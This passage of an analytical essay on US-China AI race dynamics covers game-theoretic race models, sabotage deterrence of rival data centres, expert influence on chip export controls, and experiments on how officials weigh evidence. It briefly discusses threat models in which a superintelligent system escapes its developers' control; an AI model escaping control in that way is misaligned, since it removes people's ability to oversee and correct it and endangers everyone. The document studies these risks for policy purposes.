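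Experts can also fully persuade a government without changing what it does. Suppose one government accepts that *p* is 0.10 and *q* is 0.12, while its rival still believes they are 0.02 and 0.03. The rival will race regardless, so the persuaded government does best to race too.

Mere doubt about the rival can have the same effect. If *r* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*r* − 2(1 − *r*) and racing is worth 2.5*r* − 1.52(1 − *r*). Holding back is better only if *r* is above about 0.49. Two persuaded governments could therefore race because neither knew the other had been persuaded.

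The persuaded government's strategic interest has changed, even though it acts as before. It once thought racing alone was worth 4.50, more than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, but now thinks racing alone is worth only 2.50. The game therefore supports the realist claim that rivalry can stop a state from acting on advice, but counts against the claim that advice cannot change what the state wants.

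A realist might reply that the payoffs ignore relative power. If a state cared only about its lead over its rival, a catastrophe that hurt both equally would not count against racing. Racing alone would give the state a lead of 5 × (1 − *p*), and holding back alone would leave it behind by the same amount, so it would race whatever the danger. But realists usually say that states seek power in order to survive, and a government that accepted however great a risk of destruction for the sake of a lead would defeat that purpose.

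### When states learn how close the race is

In the game, neither state learns anything about its rival's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that having this information often makes a race more dangerous.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's care is the probability that its AI is safe. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity between the teams.

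Take two teams for whom a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), and let *μ* be 2. According to the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster depends on what the teams know:

- no risk if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own;
- about 33 per cent if each team knows only its own;
- about 42 per cent if each team knows both.

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's gains too little from cutting corners to make the danger worthwhile. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks to compensate. If both capabilities are public and the teams are close, they cut corners to beat each other. But Armstrong and his co-authors found that public knowledge could be safer than private knowledge when enmity was lower and differences in capability mattered little.

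This result suggests that an institute that advises governments by measuring a rival's progress might make the race riskier, even if everyone who works there wants to make it safer. But the teams in the model learn only about capability. They already know exactly how their precautions affect the chance of disaster, so the model gives no reason to think that warnings about the danger itself will backfire.

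*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. Its model has two states, and the weaker one can win by luck. The *decisiveness* of a race is how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. More decisive races were usually more dangerous, because states had more to gain from cutting corners. Public knowledge of both states' capabilities was more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness was high. In less decisive races it reduced the danger, because states that discovered a large gap between them competed less.

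They illustrate the effects of secrecy with the race for long-range missiles. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about how many missiles they were building, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. By the time it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

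Fear of the rival clearly mattered here, as realists would expect, but official analysts had helped create that fear. The Americans had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, years after they learned that the estimates were mistaken, so those estimates cannot explain the whole build-up. Emery-Xu and his co-authors chose this case and three others to illustrate their model, and none of the four is a test of it.

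In an extension of the model, the losing state's carelessness can also contribute to a disaster. Both states then take more risks, because each state's caution protects it less. This result depends on treating overall safety as a weighted average of the two states' efforts. If each project instead posed a separate danger, as in the 19 per cent example, a state would remove more danger by stopping and so would have a stronger reason to stop.

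### When one state is ahead

The illustrative game treats the two states as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard. Each state chooses whether to race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all tasks) or to pause. The paper assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and still wins causes none.

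In the model, how bad a catastrophe would be determines whether the states race as in a prisoner's dilemma, copy each other, or both hold back. In another possible outcome, only the leader pauses, because it is likely to win anyway and would rather win safely, while the laggard continues because it sees the pause as a chance to overtake.

Their formulas show how much more a state must fear a catastrophe to pause alone than to pause with its rival. Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a small advantage in capability greatly raises a state's chance of winning. The two can then keep to a pause if each thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. For a state to pause while its rival races, it must think a catastrophe would be about 8.9 times as bad. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers these figures to about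 0.8 and 2.2. An expert who reduces uncertainty by telling governments exactly how to build superintelligence may therefore make a pause harder, even while warning them about it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the new AI safety institutes. Only the declaration and the institutes come from governments, and they reach just the two lowest levels of the five-level test. The letters and polls show what people outside government think. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

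The model by Roussel and colleagues has mathematics that is easier to check, and it shows that pausing can be in a state's own interest. Root (2026), at the research organisation RAND, reached a compatible result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He found that cooperation could become possible once a race game included risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. But the Roussel model gives both states the same view of how bad a catastrophe would be, so it cannot yet represent a state that experts have persuaded facing one that they have not.

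### Trust between rivals

In a 1978 article on the security dilemma, Robert Jervis accepted that states live in anarchy but denied that this always forces them into an arms race. He argued that cooperation is easier when defence has the advantage over attack. It is also easier when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because each can then protect itself without alarming the others.

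AI does not clearly meet either condition. If the dominance doctrine is right, the first state to build superintelligence could disarm everyone else, which would give attack an enormous advantage. But James Fearon argues in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear power's ability to strike back. If he is right, a state could come second and survive, so it would have less reason to race.

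In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's military and civilian uses are often impossible to tell apart, so inspectors would need extensive access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead form a kind of cartel to enforce visible differences between military and civilian systems.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use Jervis's ideas to argue that even a realist should reject a race to superintelligence. They grant that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous:

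- a rival that expects to lose everything has good reason to attack before the project is finished;
- a system that could defeat any army would threaten its own country if it escaped control, and haste makes that more likely;
- the few people in charge of it would have enough power to end democracy at home.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about war. It criticises the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's well-known argument for racing because the argument seems to assume that China would not attack first.

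Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a *trust dilemma*, and it has the same structure as the illustrative game when each state copies the other. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They infer that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

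That conclusion depends on how bad it is to be left behind. In their example, being left behind is only one point worse than a race between both states. Yet they also assume that the loser would be at the winner's mercy, which a state concerned with survival would regard as one of the worst possible outcomes. If being left behind were worth −20 instead of 0, a state would need to be about 72 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

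Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a government that rationally risks human extinction. It thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that if it doesn't build it, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds superintelligence. This is a simple version of the realist argument, and it fails only if American restraint would make Chinese restraint more likely.

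The main question is then whether each state could tell that the other was holding back. Katzke and Futerman agree with Dodge and Hochberg that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They think a superintelligence project would be different, because it would need enormous data centres visible to satellites and would be distinct from ordinary civilian AI. But Hendrycks and colleagues report that large companies are already paying for several projects aimed at superintelligence. Satellite images could reveal those companies' data centres but not whether the models inside were permitted. Katzke and Futerman also concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

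States might also reach a bargain that both have reason to keep without an outside authority to enforce it. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other useful discoveries in return. Such a pact reduces the danger only in some conditions. Sharing technology with a rival is also the opposite of the embargo that Dodge and Hochberg recommend.

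### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivalry might even produce restraint without trust. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage by rivals can deter states from seeking dominance through AI. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. A state could secretly spoil a rival's training runs with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres.

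Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no power would dare to bid openly for dominance, and they think the leading AI powers are already in this position. Their argument assumes that states can detect a dangerous project in time, that sabotage is relatively easy, and that a threatened state would rather attack than wait. It would have reason to attack because a rival that lost control of its AI could endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate everyone.

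In the illustrative game, sabotage would make racing alone less attractive. When *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.03, racing alone is worth 4.50. If the rival had more than a one-in-three chance of wrecking the project, leaving both states with 0, racing alone would be worth less than the 3 that each state gets when both hold back. Two states that were both holding back would then have no reason to start racing. But a state that expected its rival to race would still do better to race too, so each would still need to trust the other to hold back.

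If the threat worked, both governments might give up a great deal of capability while wanting it as much as ever. On the five-level test they would seem to have revised their interests, because they would be accepting a real setback to their own AI programmes. Researchers could easily credit the experts with a change that fear had caused. One way to tell would be to watch what a state did once it could protect its data centres. If it had held back only out of fear, it would start racing again.

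Katzke and Futerman also expect states to attack a rival's project, but they think this is one way the race could lead to war. The two papers disagree about whether an attack on a data centre would stay limited. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that stability would take work, and recommend that states make clear how they would respond to each kind of provocation, keep data centres away from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres.

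Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that cyberattacks and covert sabotage are hard to deter by threatening retaliation, because the victim may not know who was responsible. He also points out that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, true or not, so a government might attack a rival that it wrongly believes is close to a breakthrough. Experts could therefore matter a great deal even in a contest driven entirely by fear, because the government needs someone to tell it how close its rival is.

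The nuclear precedent that Hendrycks and colleagues cite also gives a government some reason to doubt threats of sabotage. They note that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

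## The view that expert advice has made states want AI more

People who hold the third view agree with Haas that experts change what governments want, but think that experts on AI have mostly made governments want more of it. In their account, officials saw AI as one promising technology among several until experts persuaded them that it would decide the balance of power. Even warnings can have this effect, because an expert who tells a president that AI could disable the country's defences is also telling him that it could disable an enemy's.

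In the illustrative game above, a government that believed racing alone carried a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe preferred mutual restraint, which was worth 3. If another adviser convinced it that winning alone was worth 6 rather than 5, racing alone would yield 0.90 × 6 − 0.10 × 20 = 3.40, and the government would again prefer it to mutual restraint. Any value above about 5.6 would be enough, so a small change in the government's estimate could make it want to race even if it still believed everything safety researchers had told it about the danger.

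### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence law, a year after China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. Other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whose companies sold computing services to the government.

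In NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, the commissioners argued that AI would bring "enormous power" to the countries that harnessed it, and that moving first would bring a significant advantage. They thought China could overtake the United States within a decade. Among other things, they wanted:

- the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026;
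- the armed forces to be ready to fight with AI by 2025;
- the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips;
- America and its allies to coordinate export controls on the equipment that makes those chips.

The commissioners also discussed the dangers of AI, but mostly as problems to manage while building it. They wanted AI systems to be reliable partly because military leaders would not adopt systems that kept failing. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which they considered infeasible and contrary to American interests at the time, but they proposed asking Russia and China to commit that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

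ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that the commission counted more than 19 of its recommendations in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. Congress passed that act before the commission's final report came out, so the recommendations must have come from earlier ones. The count cannot show how many of these measures legislators would have adopted anyway.

The commission seems to have confirmed a view that Congress already held, rather than caused it. According to NSCAI's *The Final Report*, the commission's mandate was to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security. Congress had not asked whether the country should value AI less. The commissioners may still have strengthened the belief and spread it to officials who had paid little attention to AI. Showing this would require evidence that particular officials rated AI lower before they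 heard from the commission.

### Chips as a chokepoint

A *chokepoint* is a step in a supply chain that a few companies control and buyers cannot easily avoid. In the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), Ansgar Baums traced the use of this idea against China to articles published in 2020 by Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan, then researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In 2021, NSCAI adopted the idea and argued that chipmaking equipment was the best chokepoint for export controls. Five companies, all in the United States, the Netherlands or Japan, make most of the advanced equipment.

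On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department issued export controls on chips. According to *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), an article from the Center for a New American Security, the controls banned anyone from supplying leading-edge AI chips to anyone in China. The ban also covered chips from foreign factories that used American technology, software or equipment.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, described the reasoning behind the US chip export controls in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that in 2021 and 2022 officials worked from the theory that the *scaling laws* would hold, meaning that AI would keep getting much better as developers used more computing power. People in the AI laboratories believed this, but many outside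 them did not. The controls came a month before ChatGPT, so excitement over ChatGPT cannot explain them. Officials seem to have placed more value on a lead in AI because of a theory that came from researchers.

Some of the experts behind the chokepoint idea had also joined the government, which is how Haas expected experts to gain influence. Khan moved to the National Security Council in 2021. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and a member of NSCAI, took a senior White House post the same year. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, credits several former CSET officials with driving the policy and heavily influencing Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Advisor.

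The advice may not have been the only reason for the policy. McGuire was defending a policy he had helped to make, and he said that some officials were certain of the theory, while he thought it a strong possibility. They agreed that the controls were worth having whether or not the theory was true, so officials who doubted it could support the policy too.

US officials also wanted to deny China technology before the chokepoint papers appeared. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts that the first Trump administration restricted exports to particular Chinese firms, notably the telecommunications company Huawei. McGuire said that the legal tool behind the 2022 controls came from the Trump administration's 2020 action against Huawei. Biden's officials extended it from one company to all of China for certain types of chip.

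Sullivan's stated aim went further than NSCAI's, which was a lead of at least two generations in chips. In September 2022, Sullivan said staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". NSCAI's written advice alone cannot explain that change, although former CSET staff may have argued for it in private.

The government wanted restrictions because of its rivalry with China, but expert advice probably determined what it restricted and when. The episode is also the clearest sign in the American record that experts raised a government's interest in advanced AI, because the scaling theory gave officials a new reason to value being ahead.

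The Cairo Review essay traces *compute governance*, the idea of controlling AI by restricting the hardware it needs, to researchers who worried about the misuse of AI in general. In 2021 and 2022 the focus shifted to China. The 2022 controls adopted the part of the idea that slowed China but placed no matching limit on American developers.

The controls seem to have increased China's interest as well, at least in making its own chips. Baums reports that a Chinese state fund raised roughly $20 billion after 2014 and another $32 billion in 2019, with unimpressive early results, partly because Chinese technology companies could buy better and cheaper foreign products. The controls removed that choice and got the full attention of the Communist Party leadership. But according to *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies,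 the decisive moment for China's leaders came earlier, with strict American export controls in April 2018.

Influential advice can also be partly wrong. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the 2022 rule underestimated how far developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Baums complained that policymakers had based policy on the chokepoint idea without testing it or even defining it clearly. Officials still believed the idea, and only their belief matters to whether experts change states' interests.

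### A call for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a standing body that advises Congress, recommended a programme to race to acquire *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority rating for scarce supplies.

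The commissioners' recommendation is weak evidence that advice raised the government's interest in AI. When they made it, the US government had been restricting China's access to AI chips for two years, and more than three years had passed since NSCAI told it to organise to win. Leopold Aschenbrenner had published his argument for racing that June. Congress appoints the commissioners to look for risks in America's relationship with China, so they had reason to treat AI as a contest. A year later, Congress had not created the programme they recommended.

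The recommendation did change the goal, however. NSCAI had wanted the United States to lead across many uses of AI, whereas the review commission named one capability to acquire first. If officials come to think of AI as a race with a finish line, they will expect a small lead to matter more. In the model by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, such races were usually more dangerous.

### Why experts pull in different directions

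Experts disagree about what to do partly because they disagree about what AI is. Schopmans (2026) argued in *The global governance of … what exactly?* that experts, from computer scientists to civil society groups, helped make AI a subject of global governance. Epistemic communities competed to define what AI is, what problems it causes and how to govern it. The definition affects which advice seems relevant. Officials who think of AI mainly as a weapon will want to know about China's progress, while those who think of it as a product will want to know whether it harms its users.

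*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes three groups with different visions of AI. The first warns that AGI could cause a catastrophe and wants global limits and research on controlling it. The second group, the accelerationists, see AI as a great leap for civilisation and think regulation would weaken innovation and their country's position against its rivals. The third group, critical scholars, reject both visions and point to harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance, exploitation of workers and racial bias. The first two groups both believe that AI will be immensely powerful. A government worried about a rival can take that belief from either group and ignore the rest of the advice.

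Individual experts can also give both kinds of advice. According to the Cairo Review essay, Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create a "perfect storm" for safety disasters. By late 2024 he was arguing that democracies should stay ahead and limit their rivals' access to chips. In September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down. These positions are compatible if he thinks AI is dangerous, and more so in China's hands, but a government can act on whichever advice it prefers.

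Schopmans argued in *The Limits of Authoritative Knowledge* that disputes over what AI is weaken experts' authority. Scientists can observe the climate fairly well, but experts on an emerging technology have to describe something that is still uncertain and open to many interpretations. If they disagree about what it is, they have no common language to settle the dispute, and nobody's account becomes authoritative. Schopmans expected international organisations to act less decisively as a result and used the European Commission's work on AI rules to illustrate the argument.

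A government in a rivalry may act even when experts disagree. The United States acted decisively in October 2022, although experts had not agreed on what AI would become. In 2020, Belfield had reported doubts about whether experts on military AI were united enough to match the influence of the arms controllers behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The US government did not need them to unite, because it could rely on the experts it had appointed. Disagreement may therefore weaken experts as a group while leaving some of them very influential.

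The experts who say AI is powerful also have an easier claim to prove. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, pointed out that mainstream AI researchers have to show what a system can do, and can compare results on public benchmarks, while safety researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do, which no finite set of tests can fully establish. In a pilot study of ten safety papers, Navaie found no independent verification of any paper's central claim, though nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainty. The sample was tiny and only one person coded it. But if the pattern holds, safety researchers lack one of the shared standards of evidence that Haas thought made experts persuasive.

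### Company heads as the government's experts

Officials increasingly learn about AI from the people who sell it. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* argues that governments treat company heads as impartial experts, even though those executives have an obvious interest in the outcome. In September 2024 the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia to a meeting on American leadership in AI infrastructure, and nobody from universities or civil society attended. At a closed Senate meeting on regulation a year earlier, 13 of the 22 reported guests ran technology companies.

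The article gives two reasons for this dependence. Governments lost much of their own expertise over decades of outsourcing their technology, and the cost of computing moved most advanced research into companies. In 2023, companies released 51 major machine-learning models, while universities released 15. The article also links company advice to rivalry. The heads of Scale AI and Palantir, which sell AI to the military, told a congressional committee how much AI could contribute to war and stressed the threat from China. If officials accepted that testimony, their interest in AI would rise, and the two companies might sell more.

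Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society about how the industry influences American regulation. The interviewees named these methods most often:

| Method | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering debate towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
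| Advocacy: lobbying and other direct contact with policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing research agendas or promoting particular researchers | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what to share with officials and what to withhold | 9 |

These figures reflect what informed outsiders had noticed or worried about, not how often each method worked. The interviewees were mainly concerned that companies would get weak rules or none at all. That differs from making a government want more capable AI, although a company can argue for both by warning that the country will fall behind China. Wei and colleagues also stressed that industry influence is not always harmful. They count it as *regulatory capture* only when it produces policy against the public interest, and they accept that regulators need companies' technical knowledge.

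Companies also disagree about the chip controls. The controls cost Nvidia and the equipment makers sales in China, and Baums noted that no representative of the chip industry sat on NSCAI. Anthropic, by contrast, urged the government in March 2025 to keep strict controls on chip exports to China. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, now heads national security policy at Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. His move suggests that the company and the officials who made the policy had similar views, though it came after the controls and so cannot have caused them.

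### Whether governments choose the advice they want

Realists can answer this evidence by arguing that a government in a rivalry listens to the experts who suit it, so advice and policy will match even if no expert ever changes an official's mind. Suppose half of all AI experts urge speed, half urge caution, and none of them persuades anyone. A government that already wants AI badly will appoint experts who urge speed, and a government that doesn't will appoint experts who urge caution. Policy would match the experts' advice in both countries, and a researcher might conclude that the advice had caused it.

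Haas conceded that leaders may consult experts to justify what they already meant to do. Littoz-Monnet observed in *Studying the Assembling of Expertise in Global Governance* that global policies get much of their legitimacy from claims that they are based on evidence.

The selection argument fits NSCAI well, because politicians chose its members and decided in advance which direction its advice should take. It also fits the review commission. It fits the chokepoint idea less well, because that idea began outside the government. One of CSET's main funders was Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with efforts to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so the centre did not owe its existence to officials looking for support. The Biden administration still chose to hire people from CSET and use their ideas against China.

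Changes to the chip controls after Biden left office also support the argument. The main expert case for the controls was still available in 2025, but the Trump administration followed it less consistently. It blocked sales of one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market in April and reversed that decision in July. In December it agreed to let China buy a much more advanced chip than Biden's officials would have allowed. Both administrations saw China as a rival, so a change in which advisers the president listened to, or in what the president wanted from China, explains the shift better than a change in the advice available.

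Defenders of Haas can reply that many of these advisers were not an epistemic community. Machoň notes that Haas thought such a community would lose its authority if its proposals did not follow strictly from its expert knowledge. NSCAI combined scientists with executives and former officials, and several members' companies stood to gain from the spending it recommended. The review commission's members were mostly specialists in China, trade and security. CSET's researchers come closer to the definition, because they shared a belief about what drives AI progress and a policy that followed from it.

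This reply defends Haas's theory against the charge that epistemic communities made states want AI more, but it also limits how much the theory can explain. If the people who shape a government's view of AI are mostly company heads and political appointees, a theory about disinterested professionals will leave much of their influence unexplained.

A second reply is that the advisers did count as experts, but their success is evidence against the realists. If advice can raise a state's interest in AI, that interest depends partly on ideas, and other ideas might lower it. Rivalry with China can explain why American officials wanted a lead in whichever technology mattered most, but not, by itself, why they decided before ChatGPT existed that this technology was AI built with enormous amounts of computing power.

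## Do officials change their minds when given expert evidence?

When a government picks its own advisers, it is hard to tell whether their advice persuaded anyone. Experiments can avoid this problem because the researcher decides which officials see which evidence and can compare their beliefs before and after. Researchers have run such experiments with mayors, councillors and aid officials, using evidence about schools, taxes and city services. These experiments can show whether officials respond to evidence at all, but they give only a rough indication of how officials would respond to evidence about AI.

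### Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with local governments in Brazil. In one, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores in their own town. The researchers then offered each official the result of a real study of such a programme, chosen at random from four, and asked those who received it to guess again. A simple formula describes how far an official moved:

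new belief = (1 − *w*) × old belief + *w* × the study's finding

The weight an official gave the study, *w*, is 0 if he ignored it and 1 if he adopted its finding outright. The average was about one-third, so an official who expected an effect of 0.40 and read a study that found 0.10 would end up at about 0.30. Officials moved about 46 per cent of the way towards studies with large samples and 33 per cent towards small ones, which is sensible because large studies are usually more reliable.

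Officials' responses varied widely around the average. About 28 per cent did not change their guess, 15 per cent moved it away from the finding, and 13 per cent moved it past the finding. Some of this variation is due to rounding, since officials could answer only in steps of 0.1. They made their second guess minutes after the first, so the experiment cannot show whether the new beliefs lasted.

The other experiment measured what 1,818 mayors did after a convention in Brasília in 2016. The researchers invited a random group of them to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked town officials whether their towns were sending such letters. In the control group, 32 per cent were. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points, but only 38 per cent of the invited mayors came, so an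 invitation changed policy in roughly four of every hundred towns.

These mayors learned in Levy's sense, because evidence changed their beliefs, and some of them acted on it. But the letters were cheap, easy to send and likely to bring in money. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked just as well.

### Cities that ignored their own trials

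In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to how governments communicate with the public. The cities later adopted the tested change after only 27 per cent of the trials.

The strength of the evidence made little difference. Collins reports in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 25 per cent of the changes that had seemed to backfire and 30 per cent of those with a statistically significant benefit. They adopted 38 per cent of the changes in the top third by size of effect and 17 per cent of those in the bottom third. Each third contains only about 24 trials, so that gap could be due to chance, but a real effect can't be ruled out.

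The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had changed a letter or message that the city already sent. Departments could make such changes as part of their yearly routine, whereas someone had to take the initiative to send a new message. Cost does not seem to explain this, since the pattern was the same for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. DellaVigna and colleagues also asked experts and practitioners to predict the results, and both groups overestimated how much the evidence would affect adoption.

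The Brazilian and American results are compatible. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who were offered the evidence with mayors who were not, whereas the American cities all had their own results, some better than others. Telling officials that something works can prompt them to do it even if they pay little attention to how well it works.

Existing routines may also affect AI policy. The 2022 chip controls reused the legal tool from the Huawei case. A binding limit on domestic AI developers would probably require officials to set up more from scratch, so they might be slower to adopt it even if the expert case for it were equally strong.

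### Uncertain and unwelcome evidence

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 400 people, most of them at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or worked for aid agencies. Participants estimated how much a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment and said how sure they were. They then saw invented results, better or worse than they expected and with wide or narrow margins of error, and estimated again.

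Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad news. In one analysis the difference in this weight, *w*, was about 0.17, but it was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded everyone whose *w* fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to margins of error, but the tests for this were less consistent. In a simulation based on these estimates, a typical participant who had read six studies thought the programme was about 9 per cent more effective than an ideal reasoner with the same starting beliefs would. The participant's range of plausible effects was 31 per cent too narrow.

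Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the two groups misread new evidence, so expertise may not protect people from these mistakes.

If officials neglect uncertainty about AI in the same way, they will treat an uncertain forecast as a firm one. That could help an expert who warns that people will lose control of AI, but it could equally help one who warns that China is about to take the lead. With a bias towards good news, a government that hopes AI will make it powerful would more readily believe that a system is unexpectedly capable than that it is unexpectedly hard to control. However, Hjort and colleagues looked for this bias among Brazilian officials and found little sign of it.

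Evidence was least effective in Denmark, where it touched on a political argument. Baekgaard et al., in *Role of Evidence in Politics*, surveyed 954 city councillors in 2014 and showed some of them invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools. The first school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the second had 47 and 9. The second school did better, with 84 per cent of its parents satisfied against 77 per cent at the first, but a careless reader could easily pick the first because it had more satisfied parents in total.

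When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of councillors chose correctly, and their politics made no significant difference. The researchers told other councillors that one school was public and the other private, a distinction that divides Danish politicians. Across this version and another about road maintenance, 84 to 98 per cent of councillors read the figures correctly when the answer suited their views, compared with 38 to 61 per cent of those whose views it contradicted most. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. Ordinary Danes showed a similar but slightly weaker pattern.

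In a further experiment, councillors held to their prior views more firmly when researchers gave them more evidence. The researchers had expected more evidence to make those views matter less. Julian Christensen, one of the researchers, told Quartz in *Researchers have shown that politicians don’t let facts get in the way* that the result was a surprise and "kind of depressing". Two of his co-authors, Dahlmann and Petersen, were more hopeful about the long run. They argued in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that few politicians could stay credible if they denied clear evidence for years.

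The Danish experiments tested whether councillors could read a table, and did not measure whether their opinions changed. The figures were also openly fictitious, so councillors lost nothing by misreading them. Even so, the experiments suggest why the Brazilian officials, who on average showed no tendency to interpret evidence to fit their existing views, were easier to persuade. Most of them had probably not taken sides on early-childhood programmes.

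This fits Haas's idea that experts have most influence when officials face a new problem. In 2021 few American officials had a public position on whether AI would keep improving with more computing power, so most could accept the researchers' theory without admitting a mistake. By 2026 the White House had made leading the world in AI a top priority. An expert who argued that the lead was not worth having would be contradicting a position officials had already taken, roughly like someone showing a supporter of public schools that a private school did better.

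### Role-played AI races

None of these experiments involved a rival. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game that does, *Intelligence Rising*, which three of its designers ran 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played the United States and China, and the others played large technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

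In each turn, every team chose two policies and decided how to use its research effort, without knowing what the others had chosen. Teams could keep their actions secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, sometimes by rolling dice. Research moved the teams towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that reached it could deploy it, and a final roll determined whether it was safe. If several teams deployed it, each rolled separately, and one unsafe system led to a bad ending for everyone.

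Many players knew the dangers well. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and five games were played at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Yet no team delayed deploying its system because of immediate safety concerns, and the facilitator had explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Players in the company teams often told governments that safety was important and then neglected it themselves.

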